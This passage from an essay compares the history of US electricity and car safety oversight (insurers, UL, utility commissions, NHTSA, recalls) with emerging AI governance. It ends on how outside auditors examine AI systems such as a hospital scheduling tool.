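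If hospitals already depend on AI by the third year, this lock-in means they can't pause, and faults rise to 800 and then 1,600 as before. The better audits still halve the missed share, so they miss 200 and then 400 faults in the last two years, and the total missed is 950. If suppliers are also important enough to block the audits, the total returns to 1,550.

The three totals differ only in what people can still do when the scandal comes. To choose between them, a modeller needs evidence on whether hospitals can still work without the system, who profits from the present rules, and whether auditors already have the power to demand changes. The modeller can check all three before a scandal, even though nobody can predict when it will come.

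## Electrification in the United States: who built oversight, and when

The long history of electricity in the United States shows how fast oversight follows a technology and what prompts it. Thomas Edison opened the country's first commercial power station in 1882, and by 1960 nearly every home and farm had electricity. Different groups oversaw different dangers. Fire insurers had a national wiring code by 1897, when few homes had electric light. Between 1907 and 1922, most states began to regulate what power companies charged. Utilities had no binding national rules for preventing regional blackouts until 2007.

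### How far electricity had spread at each step

Edison's Pearl Street station in New York began with 59 customers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Census takers first asked about home lighting in 1940, when 78.7 per cent of occupied homes had electric lights. For earlier years, a set of course slides, *The System Builders*, gives rougher figures of 8 per cent of homes in 1907, 16 per cent in 1912 and 34.7 per cent in 1920.

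Factories are better documented, because official surveys recorded the horsepower of their engines and motors. In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine reports that electricity supplied under 1 per cent of the power that drove machinery in 1889, 5 per cent in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. The economic historian Paul David made this slow climb famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared it with the slow payoff from computers. His factory figures match Devine's, at just under 5 per cent in 1899 and about half some two decades later. By his figures, only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting in 1899.

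| Year | Step in oversight | Electric share of factory power | Homes with electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | Insurers' laboratory issues its first test report | Under 5% | 3% at most |
| 1897 | National wiring code | Under 5% | 3% at most |
| 1906 | Safety labels on products | About a fifth | Under 8% |
| 1907 | First powerful state commissions | About a fifth | 8% |
| 1922 | Nearly thirty states have created commissions | About 60% | Over a third |
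| 1968 | Voluntary coordination of the grid | Over 85% | Nearly all |
| 2007 | Mandatory reliability standards | Over 85% | Nearly all |

The factory shares for 1906, 1907 and 1922 assume steady growth between surveys.

A factory could use electricity for years without depending on it. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how early mills replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The motor turned the same overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the looms, so a dissatisfied owner could have brought back the steam engine. Later, manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the floor to suit the work. They could not return to steam without rebuilding the factory. Most owners could still go back when the wiring code was introduced, but none could by the time the reliability rules were.

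### Fire insurers act first

Early wiring set buildings on fire, and fire insurers paid for the damage. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) reports that one group of insurers found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered. Electricians made up their own rules as they worked, and they rarely agreed with one another.

The public saw the danger of electrical fires at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. The fair had more than 100,000 electric bulbs, and the jute front of one exhibit kept catching fire. Insurers turned to William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston. The fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to *Our History* by UL Research Institutes, a successor to the laboratory Merrill later founded.

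Two insurers' associations then helped Merrill open a laboratory above a fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment. On 24 March 1894 he carried out his first test, on an asbestos insulating paper. According to the reference entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, the manufacturer claimed that the paper would neither absorb moisture nor burn. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. Its early backers had a strong reason to want honest results, because insurers would pay for the fires if Merrill passed a dangerous product.

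Testing products wasn't enough, because a sound fitting can still start a fire if an electrician installs it badly. By 1896 the country had five incompatible electrical codes, which made it hard to design products for a national market. That March, Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, called a meeting in New York. The minutes, which Mike Holt Enterprises reproduces as *Joint Conference of Electrical, Insurance and Allied Interests*, list delegates from the telegraph companies, street railways, architects and fire engineers, with Merrill representing the fire underwriters. Earley also names General Electric and Westinghouse, which made the equipment. A committee took what it thought best from the five codes and from German and English rules, and sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe. The first National Electrical Code followed in 1897.

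The delegates did not want the strictest possible code. One speaker complained that London's rules had been too conservative, and warned that if high costs stopped people from building and wiring factories, there would be "no money to pay insurance premiums". An insurer makes money by covering risks it can price, so it has reason to keep fires to a tolerable number rather than eliminate them.

### How private rules became binding

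In 1897, the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* was a set of insurers' rules that delegates had voted to recommend to their associations. Nobody was legally bound to follow it at that point, and it gained much of its early force through contracts.

In 1899 the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies advised their members to put a standard clause in every contract for electrical work. The clause required the electrician to follow the code and to use fittings from the insurers' approved list, which they revised every quarter. Mill owners who wanted to satisfy their insurer hired electricians on these terms, so the electricians bought approved fittings, and manufacturers who wanted to sell to them had to get their products approved. The insurers would also consider reliable fittings that weren't on the list. They could check the installed work, since most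 electrical inspectors at the time came from the insurance industry.

UL began labelling products that met its standards in 1906. The labels helped inspectors who could see a fuse but could not test it on the spot.

Local governments gave the rules legal force by writing the code, or a requirement for certified products, into their own laws. An official could then reject unsafe wiring even in a building with no insurance. Cities still use this method. *129 Years* (Brady, 2023) describes New York City legislation that bars anyone from selling or renting out powered mobility devices, such as e-bikes, unless an accredited laboratory has certified them to UL standards.

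Much later, UL itself had to satisfy a public body that it was competent to test. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, recognised it as a testing laboratory for five years from June 1988, after which UL had to apply for renewal (OSHA, 1995).

Private approval had already become valuable enough that the maker of a refillable fuse brought a case against UL. In 1916 the federal Bureau of Standards reported on how the fuse's fire and accident risks compared with those of approved fuses. The Online Books Page's *More about Underwriters' Laboratories* lists the report. A laboratory that can keep dangerous products off the market can also keep out safe competing ones, which is a good reason for someone outside the laboratory to be able to repeat its tests.

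Insurers and engineers built this system while electric motors still supplied a small share of factory power, and without a national catastrophe to force them. Frequent, moderately sized insurance claims gave them both the evidence and the motive. The dates support the view that institutions can adapt early, though they don't show how many fires the code prevented.

### From city franchises to state commissions

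In the late nineteenth century, city governments were mainly responsible for dealing with power companies that overcharged customers, a problem fire insurance did not cover. A city would grant a company a franchise, a contract that let it run wires along the streets for a fixed period. If the company behaved badly, the city could threaten to admit a competitor. Some officials made the same threat to extract bribes.

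In 1898 Samuel Insull, the president of Chicago Edison, asked for state regulation in his presidential address to the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body. He proposed giving each company its own territory and having a public body set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. This would protect customers from a monopoly, and protect the companies from competitors and from city governments, some of which were setting up their own electricity services.

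Changes in technology helped his case. Direct current lost too much voltage over distance for a power station to serve much more than its own neighbourhood, so a city could reasonably oversee the station. Alternating current travelled further, and large stations could produce it more cheaply than small ones. Lyon and Wilson (2012) calculate in *Capture or contract?* that by 1917 a single efficient plant could supply about a third of the average state's population. A company of that size might have to negotiate with dozens of councils, each able to see only its own part of the business.

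Massachusetts had regulated utilities since the 1880s, but with limited powers. Accounts of utility regulation usually place the turning point in 1907, when Wisconsin and New York created much stronger commissions. (Lyon and Wilson date New York's regulation to 1905, when the state set up an earlier commission for gas and electricity.) According to the Cato Institute's *Historical perspective electric utility regulation*, Wisconsin's commission could set rates, decide whether a new company could enter the market, and control the building of capacity and the issue of securities. It also had to audit utilities and prescribe uniform accounts, according to NARUC's *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies*. A regulator that sets prices at cost plus profit needs a reliable figure for cost, which uniform accounts help provide.

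Troesken (1994), in *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation*, counts nearly thirty states that created commissions between 1907 and 1922. Lyon and Wilson note that states also rushed to regulate insurance and securities between 1907 and 1913, during the Progressive Era. Electricity's own problems therefore explain only part of the timing. Some of the pressure came from the broader reform movement, which is part of what transitions research calls the "landscape".

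### Who wanted the commissions

Troesken sets out three explanations for why states created utility commissions. The public-interest explanation is that states acted because competing utilities duplicated each other's networks, fought price wars and then merged into monopolies. The private-interest explanation is that the companies wanted state commissions because cities were tougher on them. The third is that a commission works as a kind of long-term contract, assuring investors that officials won't force prices below cost and customers that the company won't exploit them.

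Troesken's own case, which covers only the gas industry in Chicago, supports the explanation that companies sought state regulation out of self-interest. In 1900 the city ordered a price cut from $1.00 to 75 cents per thousand cubic feet. The main company refused, and a federal court later held that the city had no power to set the price. The state legislature gave the city that power in 1905, and the price fell to 85 cents the next year. Troesken finds the evidence consistent with gas companies then lobbying for the state commission created in 1913 to escape regulation by the city.

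Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, used a hazard model to estimate how a state's circumstances affected the chance that it would create a commission in the next period if it didn't yet have one. States adopted regulation sooner if they were wealthier, were short of generating capacity, had strong industry and coal mining, or had fewer homes with electricity. Knittel concludes that residential customers' interests mattered as well as those of organised groups. His result also makes it unlikely that household dependence on electricity triggered the commissions, since they came sooner where fewer homes had it.

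Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, used a similar method to test whether states were trying to end the extortion of companies that had already built their plants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $2.5 million a year, spends $1.5 million running its plant and needs the other $1 million to repay the investors who paid for it. Because the company can't move the plant, a corrupt council could take almost $1 million a year in bribes or lower rates, and the company would still be better off staying open. Economists call the exposed $1 million a quasi-rent. Investors who foresee this danger may refuse to pay for the next plant.

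Neufeld found that this explanation fitted the data better than one based on interest groups competing for monopoly profits. According to Lyon and Wilson's summary of his evidence, states with more generating capacity per person, and so more investment at risk, adopted commissions earlier. Such protection could also benefit customers if it led to more plants and cheaper power. But neither Knittel's model nor Neufeld's measures what the commissions did after they opened.

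### Whether they lowered prices

George Stigler and Claire Friedland studied that question in 1962. They compared electricity prices across states in the early 1920s, when about a third of states still had no commission, and adjusted for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and hydroelectric power. They reported a price difference of under 5 per cent between regulated and unregulated states, which was statistically weak. The result startled economists, who had assumed that regulation worked, and prompted many more studies.

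The figure was wrong. Sam Peltzman explains in Chicago Booth Review's *How George Stigler changed analysis regulation* (1993) that regulated states had been coded as 10 instead of 1, and that common logarithms had been used instead of natural ones. The first error shrinks the estimated effect tenfold and the second by a further factor of about 2.3, so a 25 per cent price cut would have looked like a cut of little more than 1 per cent. With both errors corrected, the same data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter, but the estimate is still too imprecise to rule out no effect.

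Gregg Jarrell pointed out another problem in 1978. Utilities without a state commission still answered to cities, so Stigler and Friedland had compared two kinds of oversight. He found that states that adopted commissions early started with lower prices, which then fell more slowly than prices elsewhere. He took this as a sign of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates.

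Slower price falls could also have been necessary to attract investment after years of municipal corruption. To separate the two explanations, Lyon and Wilson looked at generating capacity between 1902 and 1937. Capacity should have grown faster under commissions if they had reassured honest investors, and more slowly if they had helped monopolists to restrict supply. It grew more slowly, especially in states with fast-growing cities. In one of their models, the average regulated state would have had 75 per cent more capacity in 1937 without state regulation.

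In their simplest comparison, though, the effect of regulation was indistinguishable from zero, and it became large only when they allowed for lasting differences between states or for city growth. Less capacity might also mean that a commission had stopped two companies from building rival plants on the same street. But Lyon and Wilson report that output also grew more slowly, which is harder to explain as the removal of waste.

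Economists have disputed since 1962 whether the early commissions helped customers, and the research leaves it in doubt. A threat modeller who credited an oversight body with preventing harm from the year it opened would have taken one side of that dispute for granted. The commissions also give the pessimists some support, because an institution can have a staff, audits and legal powers and still end up working for the companies.

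### Farms and blackouts had to wait

Commissions set prices for people who already had electricity but did much less for farmers, whom private companies found too scattered to serve at a profit. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) reports that under 10 per cent of American farm households had electricity in 1930 and nearly all had it by 1960. Customer-owned cooperatives did much of the work of connecting them, with federal support. By the 1930s most factories ran on electric power, so farmers had waited a long time for anyone to treat their exclusion as a public problem.

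Large blackouts became possible only after utilities connected their networks. Connected utilities can help each other during shortages, but faults can also spread between them. On 9 November 1965, a protective device in Ontario disconnected a transmission line at too low a load. The power shifted to neighbouring lines, which overloaded and disconnected, and about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States lost power. By then Americans used about 80 times as much electricity as in 1907, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*.

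Utilities responded in 1968 by setting up the National Electric Reliability Council, which wrote voluntary operating rules but had no legal power to punish companies that ignored them. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and control room operators didn't realise that their alarm software had failed. The failure spread, and about 50 million people lost power. A joint American and Canadian inquiry found that companies had broken the voluntary rules and recommended making them compulsory. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in 2007.

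The industry identified the danger, founded an organisation and wrote rules decades before anyone could enforce them. A model that counted the 1968 council as effective oversight would leave out the lack of enforcement that the 2003 blackout exposed.

### Did insurance make the difference?

Fire insurers acted early because they paid for the damage bad wiring caused. When a mill burned, the insurer received a claim, investigated it, and could demand better wiring before renewing the policy. Overcharged customers each lost a little and had no similar organisation to act for them. Farmers without electricity had no loss that an insurer would recognise. A blackout spread losses across millions of people, most of whom had to bear them alone.

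This pattern suggests that oversight comes sooner when somebody with money and technical knowledge pays for the harm and can set conditions on those who cause it. But the harms also became possible at different times. Wires could start fires in the 1880s, when the network needed for a blackout across eight states did not yet exist. If delay is measured from when each danger became practical, the gap between insurers and grid operators looks smaller. Fires are also easier to understand than a power company's accounts. Four kinds of harm in one country can't show how much of the difference in timing was due to insurance.

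The 39 years between the voluntary council and the first mandatory standards are harder to excuse. Engineers knew by 1965 that a local fault could black out a region, but no outsider both suffered the losses and had the power to insist on binding rules.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A fuse stays much the same after it passes a test, but the maker of an AI system can change it overnight. Insurers could keep their list of fittings current by revising it every quarter, but a list of approved AI systems might be out of date within days. Approval would have to cover both the version inspected and how the maker tests and releases updates.

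AI faults can also leave less evidence than a fire, as with the forty delayed patients in the hospital example. Nineteenth-century insurers already covered mills against fire, so their existing policies covered fires caused by electricity. It is a separate question whether AI insurance can put similar pressure on the people able to prevent harm.

One failed electrical fitting usually damages one building, but a fault in a widely used AI system could affect all its users at once. In that respect, AI may resemble the power grid more than factory wiring. This is discouraging, because binding oversight took longest to arrive for the grid.

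The speed of adoption also matters. The wiring code came early in electricity's adoption, but still fifteen years after Pearl Street opened. Electric motors took more than 25 years to reach 25 per cent of factory power. Nearly a quarter of American businesses reported using AI by October 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT launched. These two figures don't show equal dependence, because counting firms that have tried a tool is a much looser measure than counting horsepower. But if institutions take a set number of years to develop, however many people use the technology, the same fifteen-year delay could mean that AI is far more deeply embedded than electricity was by the time AI's equivalent of the wiring code appears.

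Finally, electricity could not do an inspector's job. Factories that installed motors still needed workers, and state commissions still needed accountants and engineers who could argue with the companies. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will take over much of that work and that the public will lose its bargaining power as a result. We can't use electrification to test that fear, because even a fully electrified country still needed people to do the work.

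## The car in the United States: what oversight did after dependence had set in

Congress first regulated the safety of car design in 1966, when the United States had 94 million registered vehicles, almost one for every two people. Until then, police, courts and state governments had dealt with the harm from cars mainly by changing how people behaved around them. The car is therefore a good test of whether oversight that starts late can still change a technology or mostly adjusts people to it.

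### Trams and bicycles came first

In *The Dynamics of Transitions in Socio-Technical Systems* (2005), Frank Geels argues that the shift from horses to cars also involved the electric tram. Electric trams spread from the late 1880s, replaced horse-drawn trams within about fifteen years, and let people live further from their work. They also accustomed city dwellers to fast machines, and cities began to treat streets more as traffic routes and less as places to meet and play.

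Bicycles became a craze in the 1890s and gave people a taste for travelling alone, whenever they liked. Cyclists campaigned for smooth roads, and bicycle makers developed air-filled tyres and metalworking methods that car makers later used. Rich people bought the first cars to race and tour for pleasure, and doctors bought them to visit patients. After 1908 Ford's Model T made cars affordable for farmers and the middle class.

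Each new tram line and paved road made it easier to build cities around cars, though nobody who approved one was deciding to do that. The number of registered vehicles then grew from 8,000 in 1900 to 9.2 million in 1920 and 26.7 million in 1930, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

### How pedestrians lost the street

The historian Peter Norton shows in *Street Rivals* (2007) that in 1910 most city people still thought anyone who drove faster than a horse was to blame for whatever happened. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour. Judges mostly defended people's right to walk in the roadway, and juries usually sided with pedestrians. By the official count, about 200,000 people died in traffic in the 1920s, though Norton thinks the true figure was higher. In cities, about three quarters of the dead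 were pedestrians.

In 1923, more than a tenth of Cincinnati's population, 42,000 people, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. The law would have adapted cars to the streets. Local car interests paid for a massive campaign against it, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. Governors had support elsewhere, and in a survey published in 1926, 318 police chiefs favoured them and 161 opposed them.

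According to Norton, the Cincinnati vote frightened the industry into organising. Car makers, dealers and motoring clubs set out to change whom people blamed. Factory safety posters gave them a model. After new laws made employers responsible for industrial accidents, the posters shifted some of the blame back to workers by ridiculing a clumsy one called Otto Nobetter. The equivalent figure in the street was the "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining the word, and at a New York safety parade a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

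Pedestrians had ignored painted crossings when the rules were not backed by ridicule. A Los Angeles traffic commission dominated by car interests hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft a new code, which took effect in January 1925. It required pedestrians to cross downtown streets at crosswalks and set fines for those who did not. The local automobile club publicised the code on the radio, and police blew whistles at offenders so that passers-by would laugh at them. Other cities used the code as a model.

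The manufacturers' trade body also started an accident news service. Newspapers filled in its forms, and the service sent back statistics with its own conclusions about fault. Before the first forms came in, George Graham, one of the trade body's leaders, had said that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924, a New York traffic magistrate had noticed that it was fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents.

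Norton documents the campaign better than its effect. Some historians hold that Americans simply preferred to drive, and Cincinnati's voters did side with the car. Pedestrians also had a more obvious reason to give way, since a car could kill them, and Norton accepts that most people kept crossing wherever they thought it was safe. Still, by 1930 most people agreed that streets were chiefly for motor traffic. That also settled the argument about the speed governor, because there is much less need to slow cars down on a street reserved for them. This happened while dependence was still forming. In 1923 the country had about a sixth as many vehicles as when Congress finally acted.

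### Licensing the driver

States also tried to control drivers. Massachusetts and Missouri passed the first licence laws in 1903, but a licence didn't always require a test, and Missouri had no test until 1952. *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), a federal table, shows how far testing lagged behind the car. The counts below cover today's fifty states, including Alaska and Hawaii before statehood.

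| End of year | Registered vehicles | States with a licence law | States that tested drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 0.5 million | 10 | 2 |
| 1920 | 9.2 million | 15 | 6 |
| 1930 | 26.7 million | 23 | 14 |
| 1940 | 32.5 million | 45 | 34 |
| 1950 | 49.2 million | 49 | 43 |
| 1960 | 73.9 million | 50 | 50 |

Rhode Island was the first state to test all drivers, in 1908. Some states began with people who drove for a living. Massachusetts, for example, examined chauffeurs from 1907 and everyone else from 1920. South Dakota was the last state to require licences and tests, with a licence law in 1954 and a test in 1959.

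It is hard to credit driving tests with much of the early improvement in safety. Deaths per mile driven fell by two thirds between 1910 and 1930, yet in 1930 thirty-six states still let people drive without passing a test. The fourteen states that required one included New York, Pennsylvania and California, so they had a larger share of the country's drivers than of its states. Better roads and more experienced drivers could have produced the same fall.

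Licensing gave states a new power to take away a driver's licence. But dependence makes that power awkward to use. A suspension is a mild punishment for someone who drives for pleasure, but someone who has no other way to get to work may lose his job.

### Whom the courts could make pay

Until 1916 an injured motorist could usually sue only the dealer who sold him the car, because he had no contract with the manufacturer. That changed after a wooden wheel on Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm, but a reasonable inspection would have revealed the weak wood. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company*, New York's highest court held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it expects to use its product, if careless manufacture would put them in danger. Other states gradually adopted the rule, which gave car makers a reason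 to inspect their parts.

MacPherson's wheel was badly made, but courts took another half-century to address cars built as intended whose design injured people in a crash. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a driver had died when another car hit the side of his, whose frame had no side rails. A federal appeals court ruled that General Motors had no duty to design for collisions, reasoning that they were not part of a car's intended purpose.

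Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another appeals court disagreed. A head-on crash had driven a steering column into the driver's head. The judges reasoned that manufacturers know some of their cars will crash, so they must take reasonable care to protect the people inside when designing them. Most courts eventually followed *Larsen*, and the court that had decided *Evans* abandoned it in 1977. The courts therefore established liability for design only after Congress had passed its own law.

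Compulsory insurance helped victims collect compensation when the driver who injured them couldn't pay. From 1927 Massachusetts required car owners to insure against injuring other people, but New York, the next state to do so, waited until 1956. The requirement did much less for car design, because it put the cost on drivers. A fire insurer could refuse to cover a mill until the owner replaced the wiring, but a motor insurer who thought a steering column was dangerous had customers who couldn't redesign it.

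### Why Congress waited until 1966

Deaths per mile had fallen for half a century without any federal rules on vehicle design, which made it easy to believe that police, road engineers and driving instructors were coping. But between 1961 and 1966 the rate rose from 4.92 to 5.50 deaths per 100 million miles. People were also driving more, so yearly deaths rose by 40 per cent to 50,894.

The industry had explained crashes as isolated cases of recklessness, a matter for drivers, traffic police and road builders. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked that explanation in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), arguing that responsibility for safety was spread across society and included the car makers (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, *Unsafe at any AUC*, 2026). He stressed the "second collision", in which the driver's body hits the inside of the car. Even when a careless driver causes the crash, the manufacturer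 has decided whether the driver hits a padded surface or a rigid steering column.

Ralph Nader's best-known example was General Motors' Corvair, whose rear suspension he blamed for loss of control. Federal tests in 1972 found that it handled no worse than comparable cars, but his argument about the second collision, in which occupants hit the inside of the car, did not depend on the Corvair. General Motors helped his case by hiring private detectives to investigate him, for which its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966.

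Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) also connects the law with the reforming mood of the time and with confidence in engineering during the race to the moon. Lawmakers assumed that safety didn't sell cars and that drivers wouldn't change their behavior, so the government would have to make manufacturers build safer cars. Dependence on the car did not prevent Congress from regulating the largest industry in the country, in which one in six Americans worked, counting suppliers and repairers.

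### From design rules to recalls

The Act created the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its main power was to set performance standards for all new vehicles, including standards that no manufacturer yet met. Almost as an afterthought, Congress also let it oversee the recall of defective cars.

NHTSA soon had trouble defending its rules in court. Mashaw and Harfst count ten cases between 1968 and 1978, of which it lost six. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a required technology would work. But manufacturers could sue before they had to comply, so nobody yet had that evidence.

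A 1972 court ruling unintentionally did further damage. The court found fault with the test for airbags and automatic seat belts but did not strike down the ignition interlock, a device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Manufacturers fitted it to 1974 models, and the public hated it. Safety advocates estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it or any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

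In the same 1974 law, Congress strengthened recalls by making repairs free to owners and doubling the fines. Courts also helped by requiring NHTSA to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars, even if nobody had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80, but NHTSA's own review found that no major new standards took effect between 1974 and 1986. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst attributed this shift from standards to recalls more to the legal environment than to pressure from the industry.

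Recalls address vehicle defects, which cause few crashes. In a 2008 study of 5,471 crashes, NHTSA attributed 2.4 per cent to the condition of the vehicle. McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, concluded that nobody knew whether the benefits of recalls justified the cost. However, Bae and Benítez-Silva, in a statistical study cited by Mashaw and Harfst, estimate that recalling a model cuts its accidents by about 10 per cent.

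Rule-making revived around 2000, but NHTSA now mostly required what manufacturers were already fitting or planning to fit. It could be very slow when it had to develop a standard itself. It began work on one for electric vehicles in 1991 and issued it in 2010, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*. The law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate hearing in 2013 that claims of a slowdown in rules and a surge in recalls don't withstand empirical scrutiny. Mashaw and Harfst answer that counting rules ignores their content. On their account, NHTSA survived by giving up the power Congress had most wanted it to use, so a threat model based on the statute would badly overstate that power.

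### Did safer cars save lives?

The official figures look like a triumph for the 1966 Act until one reads the earlier rows.

| Year | Deaths | Billion miles driven | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 1,174 | 2.6 | 45.33 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 206 | 15.12 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 458 | 7.24 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 737 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 51,091 | 1,527 | 3.35 |
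| 2000 | 41,945 | 2,747 | 1.53 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |

The rate fell by about 3.6 per cent a year between 1930 and 1961, before the Act, and by about 3.5 per cent a year between 1966 and 1980. Other things also changed after 1966. Following the oil shock of 1973, the country adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and deaths dropped by 9,000 in a year. Mashaw and Harfst report that, according to NHTSA's own research, much of the long decline was due to factors other than safety technology.

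In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman made the stronger claim that drivers who feel safer take more risks. If new equipment cuts the chance that a crash kills someone in the car by 20 per cent, and drivers respond by having 25 per cent more crashes, occupant deaths stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and pedestrians, whom the equipment doesn't protect, are worse off. Peltzman used the trend up to 1965 to predict how many people would have died without regulation. The actual total was close to his prediction, with fewer deaths than expected inside cars and more outside them.

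His result depends heavily on the forecast for the late 1960s, because a different one would give a different number of lives saved. Crandall and Graham repeated the analysis with later data in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (1984). They found some sign of riskier driving, but it took far fewer lives than the number of occupants saved. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Cohen and Einav compared states that had passed such laws in different years. Deaths among occupants fell, and deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise noticeably, as they should have if belted drivers had become reckless. The later evidence suggests that riskier driving may offset some of the benefit of a safer car, but not all of it.

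Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, calculated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 600,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. Regulators can claim only part of that total, because it includes equipment that manufacturers introduced without being required to. Seat belts also save only people who wear them, and Mashaw and Harfst credit state laws requiring belt use with finally getting motorists to buckle up.

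### What the safety rules left alone

Between 1966 and 2024, the risk of death per mile driven fell by 78 per cent. Total deaths fell by only 23 per cent, because Americans drove more than three and a half times as far. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could make each mile safer, but Congress had not asked it to make people less dependent on driving. By 1966, Americans had already arranged their homes, shops and jobs around the car.

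People outside the car also gained less than those inside it. The Act covers the whole public, but Saylor, in *The Road to Transportation Justice* (2022), argues that regulators have in practice protected the people who buy cars. He compares two dangers of sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and pickup trucks that the Senate considered in 2003. These vehicles could roll over and kill their own occupants, and in a collision they were far more likely to kill the people in a smaller car. Congress ordered a rule on rollovers, and NHTSA finished one within about two years. NHTSA accepted a voluntary agreement among manufacturers on the danger to people in other cars.

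Pedestrians got less protection. NHTSA's researchers had identified the danger of SUV and pickup design in the mid-1970s, but the agency repeatedly started work on rules and then dropped them. NHTSA researchers estimate that an SUV or pickup is up to three times as likely as an ordinary car to kill a pedestrian it hits. Pedestrian deaths rose by more than half in a decade, to over 6,500 in 2019, and Saylor blames heavier vehicles for much of the increase. The neglect is consistent with the settlement Norton describes, in which pedestrians became responsible for their own safety in the street. Once people accepted this, the shape of a car's front end no longer looked like the obvious thing to regulate.

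### Blaming the driver, and blaming the hospital manager

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating the mistake Nader attacked. "AUC" in their title stands for area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model sorts cases. A good score is evidence about only one component of a system, and they cite accidents in which every component worked as designed. They also describe how organisations push difficult decisions down to front-line staff and then blame them, such as blaming the nurse whose job was to check a medical chatbot when it recommends a harmful combination of drugs. They give a similar account of driverless cars, whose human minders can face charges.

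In the earlier hospital example, the manager who approved the faulty timetable corresponds to the driver, and the forty patients correspond to the pedestrians. The hospital might retrain her and advise patients to call if they haven't heard within three weeks. Both measures could help, as driving tests and crosswalks probably did, but the software would still misread the clinic's code.

Operators are often at fault. The 2008 crash study attributed about 95 per cent of accidents to driver error or road conditions. But the best place to prevent an injury can be somewhere other than the cause of the accident, as Nader argued about the second collision. Similarly, a scheduling system that refused to move any suspected cancer patient beyond two weeks would protect patients from a tired manager as well as from a faulty update.

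Kroll and colleagues' comparison has limits. They chose their cases because each ended in disaster, so the cases can't show how often the same habits do no harm. They also decline to consider risks from hypothetical future AI, and their lessons apply best to systems already in use.

Late oversight should be easier for AI than it was for cars in one respect, because a developer can correct every copy of a hosted system in a day. NHTSA's standards applied only to new vehicles, so old designs stayed on the road for years, and Saylor reports that owners leave more than a fifth of recalled vehicles unrepaired. But Congress had a national count of road deaths and could see when they began to rise. Nobody keeps a comparable count of patients harmed by scheduling software, so a regulator could see the error rate per booking fall every year without learning that total harm was growing.

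## Whether AI audit bodies are gaining the power to check

An audit can uncover harm that official counts miss, but only if the auditor has access to the evidence and someone is required to act on the findings. By December 2026, several leading AI companies had promised to hire outside auditors, but their promises did not specify most of what would make those auditors effective.

### What an AI auditor does

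An audit begins when the auditor and the client agree on which version of the system she will examine, for what kinds of harm, and against what standard. In the hospital example, the standard might be that nobody with suspected cancer waits more than two weeks. Without a standard, she could describe how the system ranks patients but would have no basis for saying it had failed.

The auditor then needs access to the system. At a minimum, she can submit invented referrals and read the rankings it returns. Fuller access would let her see past decisions, the maker's own test results and the training data, or examine the model's internal workings. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a system will miss problems that fuller access would expose.

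Access also determines how good her tests can be. Suppose the clinic with the misread code sends 2 per cent of referrals. If she draws 50 referrals at random, there is about a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) that none comes from that clinic. She would need to draw about 150 to cut that chance to 5 per cent. But if the records show which clinic sent each patient, she can take five from every clinic and be certain of including the faulty one.

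Finally, the auditor reports her findings, but she can seldom order a repair herself. She relies on a board that fears embarrassment, a customer who will cancel a contract, or a regulator who can impose a fine. If the client is allowed to keep the report secret, most of that pressure disappears.

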